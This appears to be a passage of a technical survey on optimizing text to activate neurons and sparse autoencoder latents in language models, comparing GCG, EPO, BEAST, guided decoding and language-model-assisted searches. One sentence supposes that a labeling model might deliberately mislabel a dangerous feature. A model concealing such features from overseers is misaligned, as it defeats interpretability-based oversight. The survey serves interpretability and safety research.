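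A model's description of a learned embedding can also be effective even when it baffles people. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) trained the embedding of one new word so that Gemma 3 4B replied with a single sentence when asked for the kind of answer the word named. When asked for synonyms of the word, the model gave "lack". The paper calls such words machine-only synonyms because they affect the model in a way that people wouldn't expect.

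The vectors in these studies represented tasks, styles or datasets, so each had to fit many examples. A vector optimized for one neuron is much less constrained. If it lies in a region where the model's behavior means little, the model's description of the vector may also mean little.

### Optimizing a label

Schulz and Fallows (2025), in *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, used a softmax mixture to find a one-token name for a feature instead of a text that activates it. Their method starts with sentences in which the feature's activation at each token is known. It prompts Llama 3 8B Instruct to classify whether a given word in a sentence is an example of a concept, with the mixture in place of the concept's name. Gradient descent then adjusts the mixture until the model's outputs match the feature's activations.

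The quantity to minimize has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{acc}} + \lambda_{\text{ent}} L_{\text{ent}} + \lambda_{\text{kl}} L_{\text{kl}}$$

The first term measures how poorly the judgments match the activations. The second is the entropy of the mixture, $-\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$, which is 0 for a single token and 0.69 for an even blend of two. Minimizing it pushes the mixture toward a single token, as the falling temperature does in Gumbel-softmax. The third penalizes tokens to which the model assigns low probability at that point in the question.

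For a feature active on animals, "rabbit" gained some weight before the mixture settled on "animal" after about 500 steps. A feature for numbers gave "number". A feature for Chinese text gave the Chinese word for "Chinese", even though the question was in English. A feature for mammals gave only "mamm", although the vocabulary contains "mammals".

The label has to predict where the feature is inactive as well as where it is active, which activation maximization never requires. This only works if the sentences include the right contrasts. In the first attempt at the mammal feature, the training data contained few animals other than mammals, so the search stopped at "animal", which predicted the activations well enough. The search failed on a palindrome feature because Llama couldn't recognize palindromes, even when Schulz and Fallows gave it the correct label.

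Schulz and Fallows see a possible use for the method in safety work, where a language model that writes the labels might deliberately describe a dangerous feature badly. Gradient descent proposes the labels instead, although a language model still has to judge the examples. The method needs a separate optimization for every feature, and Schulz and Fallows adjusted its settings by hand for each one. Their features were also artificial, with activations of exactly 0 or 1 that followed a concept chosen in advance. A real SAE latent has graded activations and may not correspond to any single token.

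## Searching over tokens while keeping the text fluent

Continuous methods can produce inputs that don't match any real tokens, and these are hard to convert back to words. A token search uses real tokens throughout. It starts with any sequence of tokens, uses the gradient to choose which single-token replacements to try, and keeps those that raise the feature's activation.

### Scoring every swap with one backward pass

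In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) devised the estimate that later token searches rely on. They wanted to find small spelling changes that make a text classifier misclassify a news story. In one case, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a story about a South African township from world news to science and technology. Finding such changes by brute force would have meant running the classifier once for every possible letter at every position.

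They estimated the effects instead. Swapping token $a$ for token $b$ changes two entries of a one-hot vector: the entry for $a$ falls from 1 to 0, and the entry for $b$ rises from 0 to 1. If $g_{i,v}$ is the gradient entry for token $v$ at position $i$, the estimated change in activation is

$$\Delta \approx g_{i,b} - g_{i,a}$$

Suppose the second word of a prompt is "cat", and the gradient entries at that position are 0.4 for "cat", 1.1 for "dog" and −0.3 for "sofa". Replacing "cat" with "dog" should then raise the activation by about 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, and replacing it with "sofa" should lower it by about 0.7. Both estimates subtract the entry for "cat", so that entry doesn't affect which replacement ranks first at that position and matters only when comparing swaps at different positions.

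Each entry is the dot product of a token's embedding with the gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding at that position. One forward pass, one backward pass and a matrix multiplication estimate the effects of all 600,000 possible token swaps in a 12-token prompt. Measuring those effects exactly would take 600,000 forward passes.

Ebrahimi and colleagues chose their changes using only the estimate. This is risky for language models because the estimate can be badly wrong for a token far from the current one, as the toy model with three tokens showed. Later methods use the estimate only to make a shortlist, then run the model on candidates from the shortlist to measure their true activations.

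The best known of these methods is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which comes from research on adversarial prompts. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the model on the current prompt and compute the gradient with respect to the one-hot vectors.
2. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the most promising gradient entries.
3. Create a batch of candidates, each of which replaces one token of the current prompt with a random token from the shortlist.
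4. Run the model on every candidate and keep the best one.

### How much the estimate helps

Cardoso and colleagues tested the estimate on 50 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B. They took intermediate prompts from earlier GCG runs and tried new token swaps on them. Half of the replacement tokens came from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient entries, and the other half came from the language model's next-token predictions at the position being swapped.

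A token near the top of the shortlist was only slightly more likely to raise the activation than one near the bottom, but the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. So the gradient occasionally identifies an excellent swap, but it ranks the rest poorly.

The gradient estimate also misses good swaps. Many of the helpful tokens from the model's predictions had mediocre gradient ranks, and some ranked very low. The lowest-ranked of these were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, which the estimate consistently undervalued.

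These results support drawing at random from a long shortlist instead of always taking the top token. They also explain why several later methods get some of their candidates from a language model's predictions. The gradient still gives some information, because when Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, more of the improvements came from tokens with good gradient ranks.

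### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

To avoid gibberish, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends GCG with a penalty for unlikely text:

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda H(t)$$

Here $f(t)$ is the feature's activation on the prompt $t$, and $H(t)$ is the prompt's mean cross-entropy. The number $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them. With $\lambda = 2$, lowering the cross-entropy by 1 offsets a loss of 2 units of activation.

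No single exchange rate suits every feature. Some features respond strongly to ordinary sentences, while others reach high activations only on strange ones, and a researcher can't tell in advance which kind a feature is. EPO therefore uses eight values of $\lambda$ at once, from 0.1 to 10, each about 1.9 times the one before. Thompson and colleagues ran it as follows:

1. Start with eight prompts, each made of 12 random tokens.
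2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of the whole objective, including the fluency penalty, and shortlist 512 tokens at each position.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt, called children. Each child has one token, at a random position, replaced by a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 256 children to measure activation and cross-entropy.
5. For each of the eight values of $\lambda$, keep the child with the highest $L_\lambda$.
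6. Go back to step 2, for a total of 300 rounds.

The same child can win for several values of $\lambda$ and fill several of the eight places. When Thompson and colleagues required eight different children instead, the results were substantially worse.

The search often gets stuck, so EPO restarts it every 30 rounds. It picks a random $\lambda$ between 0.667 and 6, keeps the best prompt for that value, and discards the rest of the population. The results are worse at first, but within about ten rounds they have usually improved at every level of fluency. Keeping one prompt lets the search explore further from a promising place.

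The search returns a set of prompts in which none beats another on both activation and fluency. This set, called a Pareto frontier, ranges from readable prompts with weak activation to gibberish with strong activation. The researcher chooses a prompt from this set after the search has finished. GCG is the special case with one prompt and $\lambda = 0$.

A different language model can measure fluency if it splits text into the same tokens as the model under study. Thompson and colleagues found that larger models gave prompts that people understood better, but for simplicity they used Pythia-12B both as the model under study and to measure fluency. A run took about 200 seconds on one GPU, mostly because every child prompt needs its own forward pass.

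In other work, the same researchers found that shortlisting only 32 tokens per position made the search converge faster but the prompts much less fluent. They suggest starting with a short list and lengthening it during the search. They did not tune any of these settings systematically, and they warn that bad settings can stop EPO from producing fluent text.

### What fluency costs

For neuron 0 in layer 2 of Pythia-12B, Thompson and colleagues list eight prompts from one run. The readable one that ends with "agencies. In Chap" has an activation of 2.59 and a cross-entropy of 4.40. The most strongly activating one has an activation of 6.71 and a cross-entropy of 11.96. The two prompts have equal scores when

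$$2.59 - 4.40\lambda = 6.71 - 11.96\lambda$$

which gives $\lambda = 4.12 / 7.56 \approx 0.55$. Above that value the readable prompt scores higher, and below it the gibberish does.

At that point, however, neither of them is the best of the eight. Both score about 0.2, while a prompt between them, with an activation of 5.89 and a perplexity of 2,057, scores about 1.7. Repeating the calculation for each pair of neighbors on the curve shows which prompt wins at each exchange rate:

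| Activation | Perplexity | Cross-entropy | Best when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 42 | 3.75 | above 4.1 |
| 2.54 | 79 | 4.37 | 1.6 to 4.1 |
| 2.59 | 82 | 4.40 | 1.15 to 1.6 |
| 3.93 | 263 | 5.57 | 1.06 to 1.15 |
| 4.71 | 549 | 6.31 | 0.89 to 1.06 |
| 5.89 | 2,057 | 7.63 | 0.21 to 0.89 |
| 6.22 | 9,698 | 9.18 | 0.18 to 0.21 |
| 6.71 | 156,520 | 11.96 | below 0.18 |

A search with only one $\lambda$ would find one row of this table, and a slightly different $\lambda$ could give a very different result. Between 0.8 and 1.2, the winning prompt changes three times, and its activation falls from 5.89 to 2.59. At the other end of the table, raising the activation from 5.89 to 6.71 multiplies the perplexity by 76.

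Requiring fluent text also reduces activation much more for some neurons than for others. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on each of six neurons and selected the prompt with the highest activation among those with a perplexity below 100. For a neuron in layer 17, the selected prompt reached 84 percent of the highest activation in the run. It begins with "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV", which is odd but readable. For a neuron in layer 7, the selected prompt reached only 6 percent of the highest activation.

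Comparing prompts along the curve can show which tokens matter. A neuron in layer 27 has an activation of −0.11 on the prompt "wont get it. I think Jace is the best." Replacing the final period with the letter "m" raises the activation to 2.27 and hardly changes the fluency.

Thompson and colleagues also made this kind of comparison more systematically, which helps separate the parts of a prompt that the feature depends on from filler. For each position in a finished prompt, they used the gradient to choose 32 replacement tokens and measured how much each one lowered the activation. If every replacement lowers it a lot, the exact token is important, but if only some do, the feature probably responds to a range of tokens there. By this test, the neuron in layer 2 responded to the last few tokens of its prompt, while those in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier ones.

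### The "example" neuron

The most detailed case is the "example" neuron, neuron 5 in layer 10. Its highest activation per run varied from 2.4 to 10.2 over the 60 runs. Among readable prompts, those with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6.

Together, the runs gave a detailed picture of the neuron. Some prompts are almost ordinary text, such as "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", which has an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. Others contain misspellings, including "Exsample" and "exmaple". A person listing likely triggers might not think of these, and Thompson and colleagues note that finding "exmaple" in a corpus would mean scanning a lot of text.

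A third group combines phrases that writers would normally use separately, such as "example f.ie." and "for EX'd example". Thompson and colleagues take these as a sign that the neuron responds to several phrases and sums their effects. That is plausible, but the activations they list don't clearly support it. "Example f.ie." reaches 7.43, about the same as the ordinary sentence about frequency. The two strongest prompts, at 10.16 and 10.13, contain only "example," and "so for example", surrounded by gibberish. Testing the idea would require adding and removing single phrases while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed.

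Thompson and colleagues compared these prompts with the 64 passages that activated the neuron most in 500 million tokens of the Pile. EPO's prompts covered the same range of activation and fluency as the passages and extended well beyond it. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is ordinary for such short text, EPO's prompts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than the passages did. Finding them took 60 runs of 200 seconds each, or more than three hours for a single neuron.

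EPO is designed to maximize the neuron's activation, so the 60 runs also provide little information about the unrelated prompts that produce activations below 5.

Even the prompts that most strongly activated neuron 1,000 in layer 3 had no single theme. They included words for components, such as "modules" and "subsystem", list markers such as "1:" and "2:", and the word "depending". EPO found prompts that activated the neuron more strongly than the best dataset example, which reached 4.6, but Thompson and colleagues could not work out what the neuron does.

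### Output words

Thompson and colleagues also used EPO to find prompts that make the model predict a chosen word. They maximized the word's logit minus the highest logit of any other word, which is positive when the chosen word is the most likely. Without restrictions, the search often just repeated the word several times, so they banned prompts that contained it in any form.

For "grand", one result was "Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its", with a difference of 3.48 and a perplexity of 115. The missing phrase is presumably "grand opening". For "dog", the prompts included the French word "animaux" and the word "canine", which the ban did not cover.

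*ContextBench* includes a similar task in which the search may edit only one sentence of a short story. In one story, a politician proposes a healthcare plan, and the edit should make economists more likely to call it "rash" than "sound". *ContextBench* reports that EPO inserted "shingles", "fever" and "headache", which make "rash" likely as the name of a skin condition. The edit made no sense in the story, but it revealed a connection the model had learned.

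### Where dataset search did slightly better

The comparison is less favorable to EPO for random directions in the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer adds to and passes on. Thompson and colleagues picked 50 random directions at each of seven layers and looked for prompts whose activations pointed as far as possible along each one. They tried 1,024 random prompts, a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile, and EPO.

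Some directions are easier to reach than others. To allow for that, they measured each result $a$ by how far it was above the average for random prompts:

$$z = \frac{a - \mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{random}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{random}}$ are the mean and standard deviation over the 1,024 random prompts.

With no limit on fluency, EPO reached the highest values. The dataset scan reached slightly higher values than EPO's prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, although the two sets of results overlapped heavily. Making EPO's prompts about as fluent as the Pile lowered their alignment by around three standard deviations.

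The limit of 6 applied only to EPO, since dataset passages are natural text by definition, and this gave the dataset a small advantage. But the scan covered only a fifth as much text as in the comparison for the "example" neuron, and a longer scan could only have improved its results. The scan also took far less time, since running EPO once for each of the 350 directions would take about 19 hours.

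A random direction probably doesn't represent a single concept, so this result may not apply to features people want to interpret. But it does show that EPO has no general advantage over real text when its prompts have to be plausible.

### SAE latents

Thompson and colleagues worked with neurons and random directions and recommended trying SAE latents next, which Shabalin and others did later in 2024. According to Cardoso and colleagues, the method worked well on latents of a small Gemma model and produced moderately interpretable prompts.

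Shabalin's group also looked for prompts that activate two latents together. Adding the two activations $a$ and $b$ is a poor objective for this, because the search can raise the easier one and ignore the other. They used a formula that rewards balance:

$$\left(a^{0.1} + b^{0.1}\right)^{10}$$

Two activations that sum to 10 get a score of 10 if they are 10 and 0, about 3,260 if they are 9 and 1, and 5,120 if both are 5. Cardoso and colleagues later used this formula with ADAPT, their own search method. For a latent about Marvel films and another about magnets, they got a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark. Not every pair has a solution, because if each latent responds only to its own few tokens, there may be no single token that activates both.

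*ContextBench* reports the first large test of plain EPO on latents, using 205 of different kinds from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each method, the researchers took the prompt with the highest activation among those with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The lower limit excludes text that is predictable only because it repeats itself. Within this range, EPO beat the top corpus example on 95 percent of latents. It beat GPT-4o, which was given the top corpus examples and a description of the latent, on 97 percent.

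The upper limit makes these results look better than they are. A cross-entropy of 9 means a perplexity of about 8,100, while the limit of 6 that Thompson and colleagues use for plausible text means about 400. In the table for the layer 2 neuron, the range from 3 to 9 would include the prompt with a perplexity of 2,057, which contains the non-word "folkspackage". The 95 percent figure therefore shows that EPO can beat the corpus with text that isn't complete gibberish, but not that it can do so with text that reads naturally.

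Cross-entropy seems to be a reasonable measure of fluency. On a subset of the prompts, *ContextBench* found a correlation of 0.94 between people's ratings and low cross-entropy.

Some of the prompts corrected misleading impressions from other evidence. The top corpus examples for one latent suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but searches based on EPO found prompts naming famous people from the past that activated it more strongly. Another latent's description misled GPT-4o, while the searches showed that the latent responded mostly to the number 1. These are selected cases, but discoveries like these would justify the computing time.

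### When EPO loses to GCG

Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG reached a higher activation than EPO on 63 percent of 486 latents from Gemma 2 2B. In *ContextBench*, by contrast, EPO beat GCG on 92 percent.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from how the methods were compared. *ContextBench* counted only prompts within its fluency range, and most of GCG's fell outside it. Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations, so EPO got no credit for fluency. They also ran GCG on six prompts independently and took the best result. EPO kept six prompts too, but they compete with each other, and the population soon consists of small variations on one prompt. GCG in effect got six separate attempts, which helps when results depend so much on the starting point.

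With 50 rounds, six prompts and 32 children per prompt, EPO also tested only 9,600 candidates per latent, an eighth of the number that Thompson and colleagues used in the original experiments. GCG tested the same number, so this doesn't explain why it won, but EPO might have caught up in a longer run. Several independent GCG runs look like the better choice for someone who wants only the highest activation in a short time. EPO is more useful when the prompts have to be readable.

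### Later versions of the scheme

Most changes to EPO since 2024 add new ways to generate children. The version that Cardoso and colleagues tested could insert and delete tokens, so its prompts ranged from 8 to 15 tokens. It generated half of its children by gradient-guided swaps and a fifth by swaps drawn from the language model's predictions. Two of EPO's creators had introduced these operations in work on adversarial prompts. In *ContextBench*, other language models periodically rewrite EPO's prompts.

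Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) also used gradient shortlists, forward passes and a fluency term together outside interpretability. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, they used this combination to make English sentences harder to translate. They started from real sentences so that the search only had to preserve grammar instead of creating it.

Computing time remains the main obstacle. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tried EPO and GCG on Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model than those in the earlier tests. They searched for text whose activations point in the same direction as a given activation vector, and compared both methods with a language model they had trained to write such text directly. For each vector, GCG took 82 times as much computing time as generating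 64 texts with the trained model, and EPO took 280 times as much. The searches were so slow that the researchers tested them on only 64 vectors, and the trained model still beat both by a wide margin. These figures exclude the computing time needed to train the model, and training it is worthwhile only for someone with many directions to interpret.

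## Having a language model write the activating text

A token search such as EPO tries many strings that no person would write and then penalizes them for being unlikely. A language model can instead propose the text, so that the search considers mostly plausible candidates. The language model then serves the same purpose as smoothness penalties and image generators do for pictures. Here, "writer" means the model that proposes the text and "target" means the model that contains the feature, though one model can be both.

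The methods differ mainly in how much information the language model is given about the target. Some provide only a description of the feature, while others have the model revise prompts that a gradient search has already optimized.

### Prompting a writer

The simplest method is to tell a capable language model what the feature responds to and ask for sentences that should activate it. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a description of a feature and asked for five sentences that should activate it and five that should not. They ran all ten through the target model, took the feature's highest activation in each sentence, and compared the averages of the two groups.

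With the best descriptions, the sentences written to activate a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced a higher average activation than neutral text about 90 percent of the time. For SAE latents in the residual stream of Gemma 2, the figure was about 67 percent, even with descriptions that combined two kinds of evidence. This is an easy test because the sentences only have to produce more activation than neutral text, not more than the best passages in a corpus.

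A polysemantic neuron needs several descriptions. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits a neuron's weights into parts with separate meanings. One neuron in Gemma 2 2B has parts for words about time, for negation, and for code that builds graphical interfaces. Gemini 2.0 Flash then writes 40 activating and 40 neutral sentences for each part.

A language model can also describe a feature from a list of the words that the feature makes more likely, without seeing text that activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues got each list by multiplying a feature's direction by the matrix that the target model uses to score next tokens. They used such descriptions to find inputs that activate some "dead" latents of Gemma 2, for which no one had found activating text. The method is risky because a feature can promote words unlike the ones that activate it. For example, one of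 their features is active on text about business competition but promotes words about war.

A language model can also write activating text from examples alone. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activated an SAE latent, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated it. They left out descriptions of the latent because adding automatically generated ones had made the new text less likely to activate it. After looking at samples, they thought the descriptions were sometimes too general.

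Most latents were active on most of the new passages. But of 1,347 latents that an automatic test rated as easy to interpret, 82 were active on no more than half of the passages written for them, and 23 on no more than a fifth. People judged 79 percent of the failed passages indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83 percent of real examples, so the quality of the writing doesn't seem to be the problem. A writer can therefore reproduce everything a person sees in the examples without reproducing what activates the latent.

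### Beam search over the model's own predictions

If the target model does the writing, the program can measure the activation after every token. Cardoso and colleagues tested a simplified version of BEAST, a beam search that builds prompts from left to right:

1. Keep a set of 128 prompts, called the beam.
2. For each prompt, sample 32 likely next tokens from the target model's predictions.
3. Run the model on the resulting 4,096 longer prompts.
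4. Keep the 128 with the highest activation, and repeat until the prompts are ten tokens long.

The search needs no gradients. Each forward pass gives both the activation of the current prompt and the predictions for the next token. The search uses the predictions to choose which tokens to try, then selects which prompts to keep by activation alone.

BEAST reached a higher activation than EPO on half of the 486 latents from Gemma 2 2B, and it beat GCG on 44 percent of them. It did relatively well in the last layers and poorly in the first. These results are respectable for a method that doesn't use gradients, but BEAST could test about 41,000 prompts per latent, more than four times as many as EPO or GCG.

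The method's main weakness is that it adds tokens only at the end. Cardoso and colleagues measure a latent's activation at the last token, and every step of the search puts a new token there. In their hypothetical example, a latent responds only to "foo". Once the search has found "foo", it can keep the activation high only by adding another, so it ends with "foo foo foo". Changing the words before the first "foo" might have raised the activation further.

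ADAPT, the paper's own method, therefore starts with a beam search that can also insert tokens in the middle of a prompt. It then swaps tokens, choosing some replacements by gradient and others by the model's predictions. It beat BEAST on 84 percent of the latents.

### Guided decoding

Guided decoding also writes one token at a time, but it includes the probability of each token in the score. For a candidate token $v$ after the text $t$, the score is

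$$s(v) = \ln p(v \mid t) + \beta f(t, v)$$

where $f(t, v)$ is the feature's activation once $v$ has been added, and $\beta$ sets how much activation counts. Suppose there are three candidates:

| Candidate | Log probability | Activation | Score with β = 1 | Score with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Second | −3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Third | −8 | 6.0 | −2.0 | 4.0 |

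The second candidate wins when $\beta = 1$, but the third wins when $\beta = 2$, even though the model gives it a probability of only about 1 in 3,000. The second candidate is best only when $\beta$ is between about 0.87 and 1.43, so a small change in $\beta$ can change the result from ordinary text to strange text.

This is closely related to EPO's objective. The log probabilities of the $n$ tokens in a prompt add up to $-nH$, where $H$ is the mean cross-entropy. Ranking finished prompts by total log probability plus $\beta$ times activation therefore gives the same order as EPO's objective with $\lambda = n/\beta$. For a 12-token prompt and $\beta = 2$, $\lambda$ is 6. But a guided decoder has to choose the early tokens before the rest of the prompt exists, while EPO can change any token later.

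That makes narrow features difficult. Shabalin's group, which applied EPO to SAE latents in 2024, also tried a guided-decoding method from research on adversarial prompts, but reports in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* that it "didn't work for maximizing arbitrary features". A likely reason, raised in Daniel Tan's informal working notes on the same idea, is that the model may give low probability to the tokens that lead up to the trigger. Suppose a latent responds only to the last word of an unusual three-word phrase. The first two words have low probability and no activation to make up for it, so the decoder prefers ordinary words. Raising $\beta$ doesn't help because it multiplies an activation of zero.

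The method should work better when the score of a partial text predicts the score of the finished one. Hu and colleagues found that this was generally true when they used beam search to put soft prompts into words. Their search beat sampling many complete descriptions and keeping the best, at every amount of computation they tried.

Themes also build up gradually. *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (2024) describes an attempt to generate a story that would produce a chosen pattern of activity in a person's prefrontal cortex. The experiment used a beam search guided by a model that predicted brain responses from activations in layer 33 of OPT-30B, a language model. The story's theme changed as needed to match the pattern in the predicted responses, but the person's brain did not reliably produce it. The search still found text that scored well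 on a measure computed from a language model's activations, which is the part of the task relevant to feature visualization.

These two cases suggest that guided decoding suits features for topics and styles better than features for particular phrases. Neither case involved neurons or SAE latents, though.

### Rewriting the results of a search

A language model can also improve text that a gradient search has found. *ContextBench* introduced EPO-Assist, a version of EPO that sends its current prompts, ranked by activation, to GPT-4o every 50 rounds. GPT-4o is instructed to look for patterns in them and write new prompts. These should include grammatical paraphrases of the best prompts, at least one close imitation of the top prompt, and enough variety to cover different guesses about what activates the latent. GPT-4o gets no description of the latent and no corpus examples. EPO then continues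 from the new prompts.

Having GPT-4o write the text helps when improving a readable phrase requires changing several words at once, because each change alone lowers the score. EPO swaps one token at a time and would reject the first change, while GPT-4o can make all of them together.

An option that needs much less compute is to start the search from a natural phrase. Saini and colleagues used EPO to steer models away from unwanted behavior such as sycophancy. They found that starting from a phrase like "Please answer honestly" instead of random tokens gave more fluent prompts that were nearly as effective. But the starting phrase doesn't restrict where the search can go, and the most effective prompts were still often fragmented, incoherent or in several languages.

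### Refilling the less active words

EPO-Inpainting, the other new method in *ContextBench*, keeps the most active tokens and rewrites the text around them. It uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model trained to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text, so LLaDA can use the words on both sides of a gap.

Every 15 rounds, the program keeps the quarter of the tokens where the latent is most active. It also keeps each of the other tokens with 25 percent probability, to preserve some of the grammar, and LLaDA refills the rest. In a 36-token prompt, the program keeps the 9 tokens where the latent is most active and about 7 others, and LLaDA replaces about 20. EPO then resumes swapping tokens, which may make the text less fluent again until the next refill.

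EPO-Inpainting is weakest when a latent is active on one token because of another. Shabalin's group describes a latent in a small Gemma model that is active on the "and" between two names. EPO-Inpainting would keep the "and", but it would mask the first name three times out of four unless that name was also among the most active tokens. LLaDA might then replace the name with something other than a name.

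*Neuron to Graph* (2023), an older method, replaces the tokens that matter most for the activation, whereas EPO-Inpainting makes the text around them easier to read. It starts from corpus passages that activate a neuron and takes the replacements from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It keeps a new passage if its activation is more than half that of the original. The passages it keeps show which other words can activate the neuron in place of the important ones.

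*Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (2025) uses a protein language model to generate sequences that activate one of the model's own neurons. Proteins are chains of amino acids, which the model treats as tokens. Starting from a random sequence, the program masks some positions and raises the neuron's activation while the model fills them in. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps and keeps the sequence with the highest activation. The same approach might work on text for features of a model like BERT or LLaDA, which can fill in gaps. A model like GPT-2 can only continue a text, so it would need another model to fill in the gaps.

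### The ContextBench results

*ContextBench* gives the most direct comparison of a prompted writer (GPT-4o), plain EPO and the two combined methods. The table covers only outputs within the benchmark's fluency range, a cross-entropy of 3 to 9. The last column gives the average activation of those outputs, on a scale where 1 is the highest activation among the corpus examples.

| Method | Latents on which it beat the top corpus example | Average relative activation |
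|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 0.45 |
| GCG | 68.8% | 2.11 |
| EPO | 95.1% | 3.11 |
| EPO-Assist | 94.9% | 3.56 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.9% | 3.79 |

The gradient search accounts for most of the improvement, and the evidence that adding a language model to EPO helps further is weak. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60 percent of latents, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 50.5 to 69.6. EPO-Assist beat plain EPO on 57 percent, with an interval that includes 50. Both methods gained the most on latents that respond to a wide variety of words.

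Adding LLaDA or GPT-4o to EPO takes little extra time. A round of EPO took about 1.05 seconds on the researchers' graphics processor, so 150 rounds take a little over two and a half minutes. LLaDA adds about 6 seconds to that, and GPT-4o about 20.

The fluency range puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage. More than half of its outputs fell outside the range, probably because many were more predictable than the lower limit allows. Counting all of its outputs raises its average from 0.45 to 0.68, still well below the best corpus examples.

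The benchmark contains 205 latents, but these percentages seem to cover only the 102 from Gemma 2 2B. The appendix repeats the comparison for those 102 alone, and all but one or two of the figures are identical. One exception is EPO's score against the corpus, which is 95.9 percent in the appendix instead of 95.1.

The ranking also depends on what the search maximizes. The table uses the highest activation at any single token. When the researchers maximized the average activation over the whole text instead, EPO-Inpainting beat the top corpus example on only half of the latents, and GCG beat all three versions of EPO more often than not.

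The correlation of 0.94 between people's fluency ratings and low cross-entropy comes from the benchmark's story-editing task, for which five people rated 80 texts. Prompts for SAE latents can be much stranger than edited story sentences, so cross-entropy may be a less accurate measure of their fluency.

### Triggers that a fluent writer leaves out

A strong language prior tends to favor expected text, which is a problem when the feature responds to something odd. In *ContextBench*, GPT-4o followed a misleading description from Neuronpedia, a public catalog of latents, and missed a latent's main trigger, the number "1". GPT-4o also wrote the text in EPO-Assist, so the better result there came from giving it prompts ranked by measured activation.

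Even with better information, a writer told to produce natural, grammatical sentences is unlikely to try "exmaple", the misspelling that activates the "example" neuron. A beam search that samples 32 likely tokens at each step would rarely reach it. In guided decoding with $\beta = 1$, a token with a log probability of −14 needs an activation more than 13 higher to outscore an ordinary token at −1.

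High probability doesn't guarantee natural text either. Shabalin's group found that Gemma assigned high probability to odd word fragments such as "increa" and "maneu" at the very start of a text. The fluency penalty therefore favored prompts that began with these fragments, until the researchers put the model's usual chat opening before the prompts. They also note that text that maximizes probability isn't typical of what the model would write. A set of such prompts can't represent the ordinary range of text that activates a feature.

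### Training and steering the writer

Reinforcement learning could train a language model to produce triggers it wouldn't otherwise have proposed. The model writes text, the program measures the feature's activation, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. The closest example, again from biology, is *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026), which trains a protein generator with SAE latents as the reward. It compares this with a simpler method that leaves the generator's weights unchanged and adds the latents' directions to its activations at every position.

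For text, researchers have mostly trained models on related tasks. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses activation scores as feedback to train a model to write descriptions of latents. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a model to write text that matches a whole activation vector, rather than text that maximizes one latent.

Newer sampling methods could help with phrases whose first words produce no activation. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) uses gradients to sample text that is likely and also scores well on a separate measure. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) steers a diffusion language model towards high-scoring text by following several partly masked texts at once and favoring the promising ones. Either method could use a feature's activation as the score, although neither was designed for this. A diffusion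 model can fill in the last word of a phrase before the first, so it could start from the trigger and then find words that lead up to it. It would still have to find the trigger, which is hard when a latent is inactive on almost all text.

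## Why token searches get stuck and whether unreadable results still inform

A token search has clearly failed when its activation levels off below that of a known corpus passage. Cardoso and colleagues use this to measure how hard a latent is for GCG. Let $a_s^{(t)}$ be the activation of prompt $s$ after round $t$, and $a_{\max}$ that of the best corpus example. The difficulty over $S$ prompts and $T$ rounds is

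$$D = \left(\frac{1}{ST}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\max\big(a_s^{(t)},\,0\big)}{a_{\max}}\right)^{-1}$$

If all the prompts quickly match the corpus example, $D$ is about 1. If they all level off early at a quarter of the example's activation, $D$ is about 4. A high value may reflect the prompt length rather than a poor search, because GCG's prompts had only ten tokens and some latents may need more context.

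The other sign of failure is that repeated runs end far apart, as they did for the "example" neuron. Different starting prompts could explain that, so Cardoso and colleagues also ran GCG three times from each of two prompts on 50 latents from later layers of Gemma 2 2B, favoring difficult ones. The median gap between the best and worst of three runs from the same prompt was 0.20 of the top corpus activation. If the best passage activates a latent at 50, that is a gap of 10, caused only by the random choice of which swaps to try.

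Luck matters this much partly because the gradient estimate ranks most swaps poorly. With ten positions and 512 shortlisted tokens for each, a prompt has 5,120 possible swaps. GCG tests only 32 of them per round, so chance largely determines whether it tries one of the few excellent swaps early.

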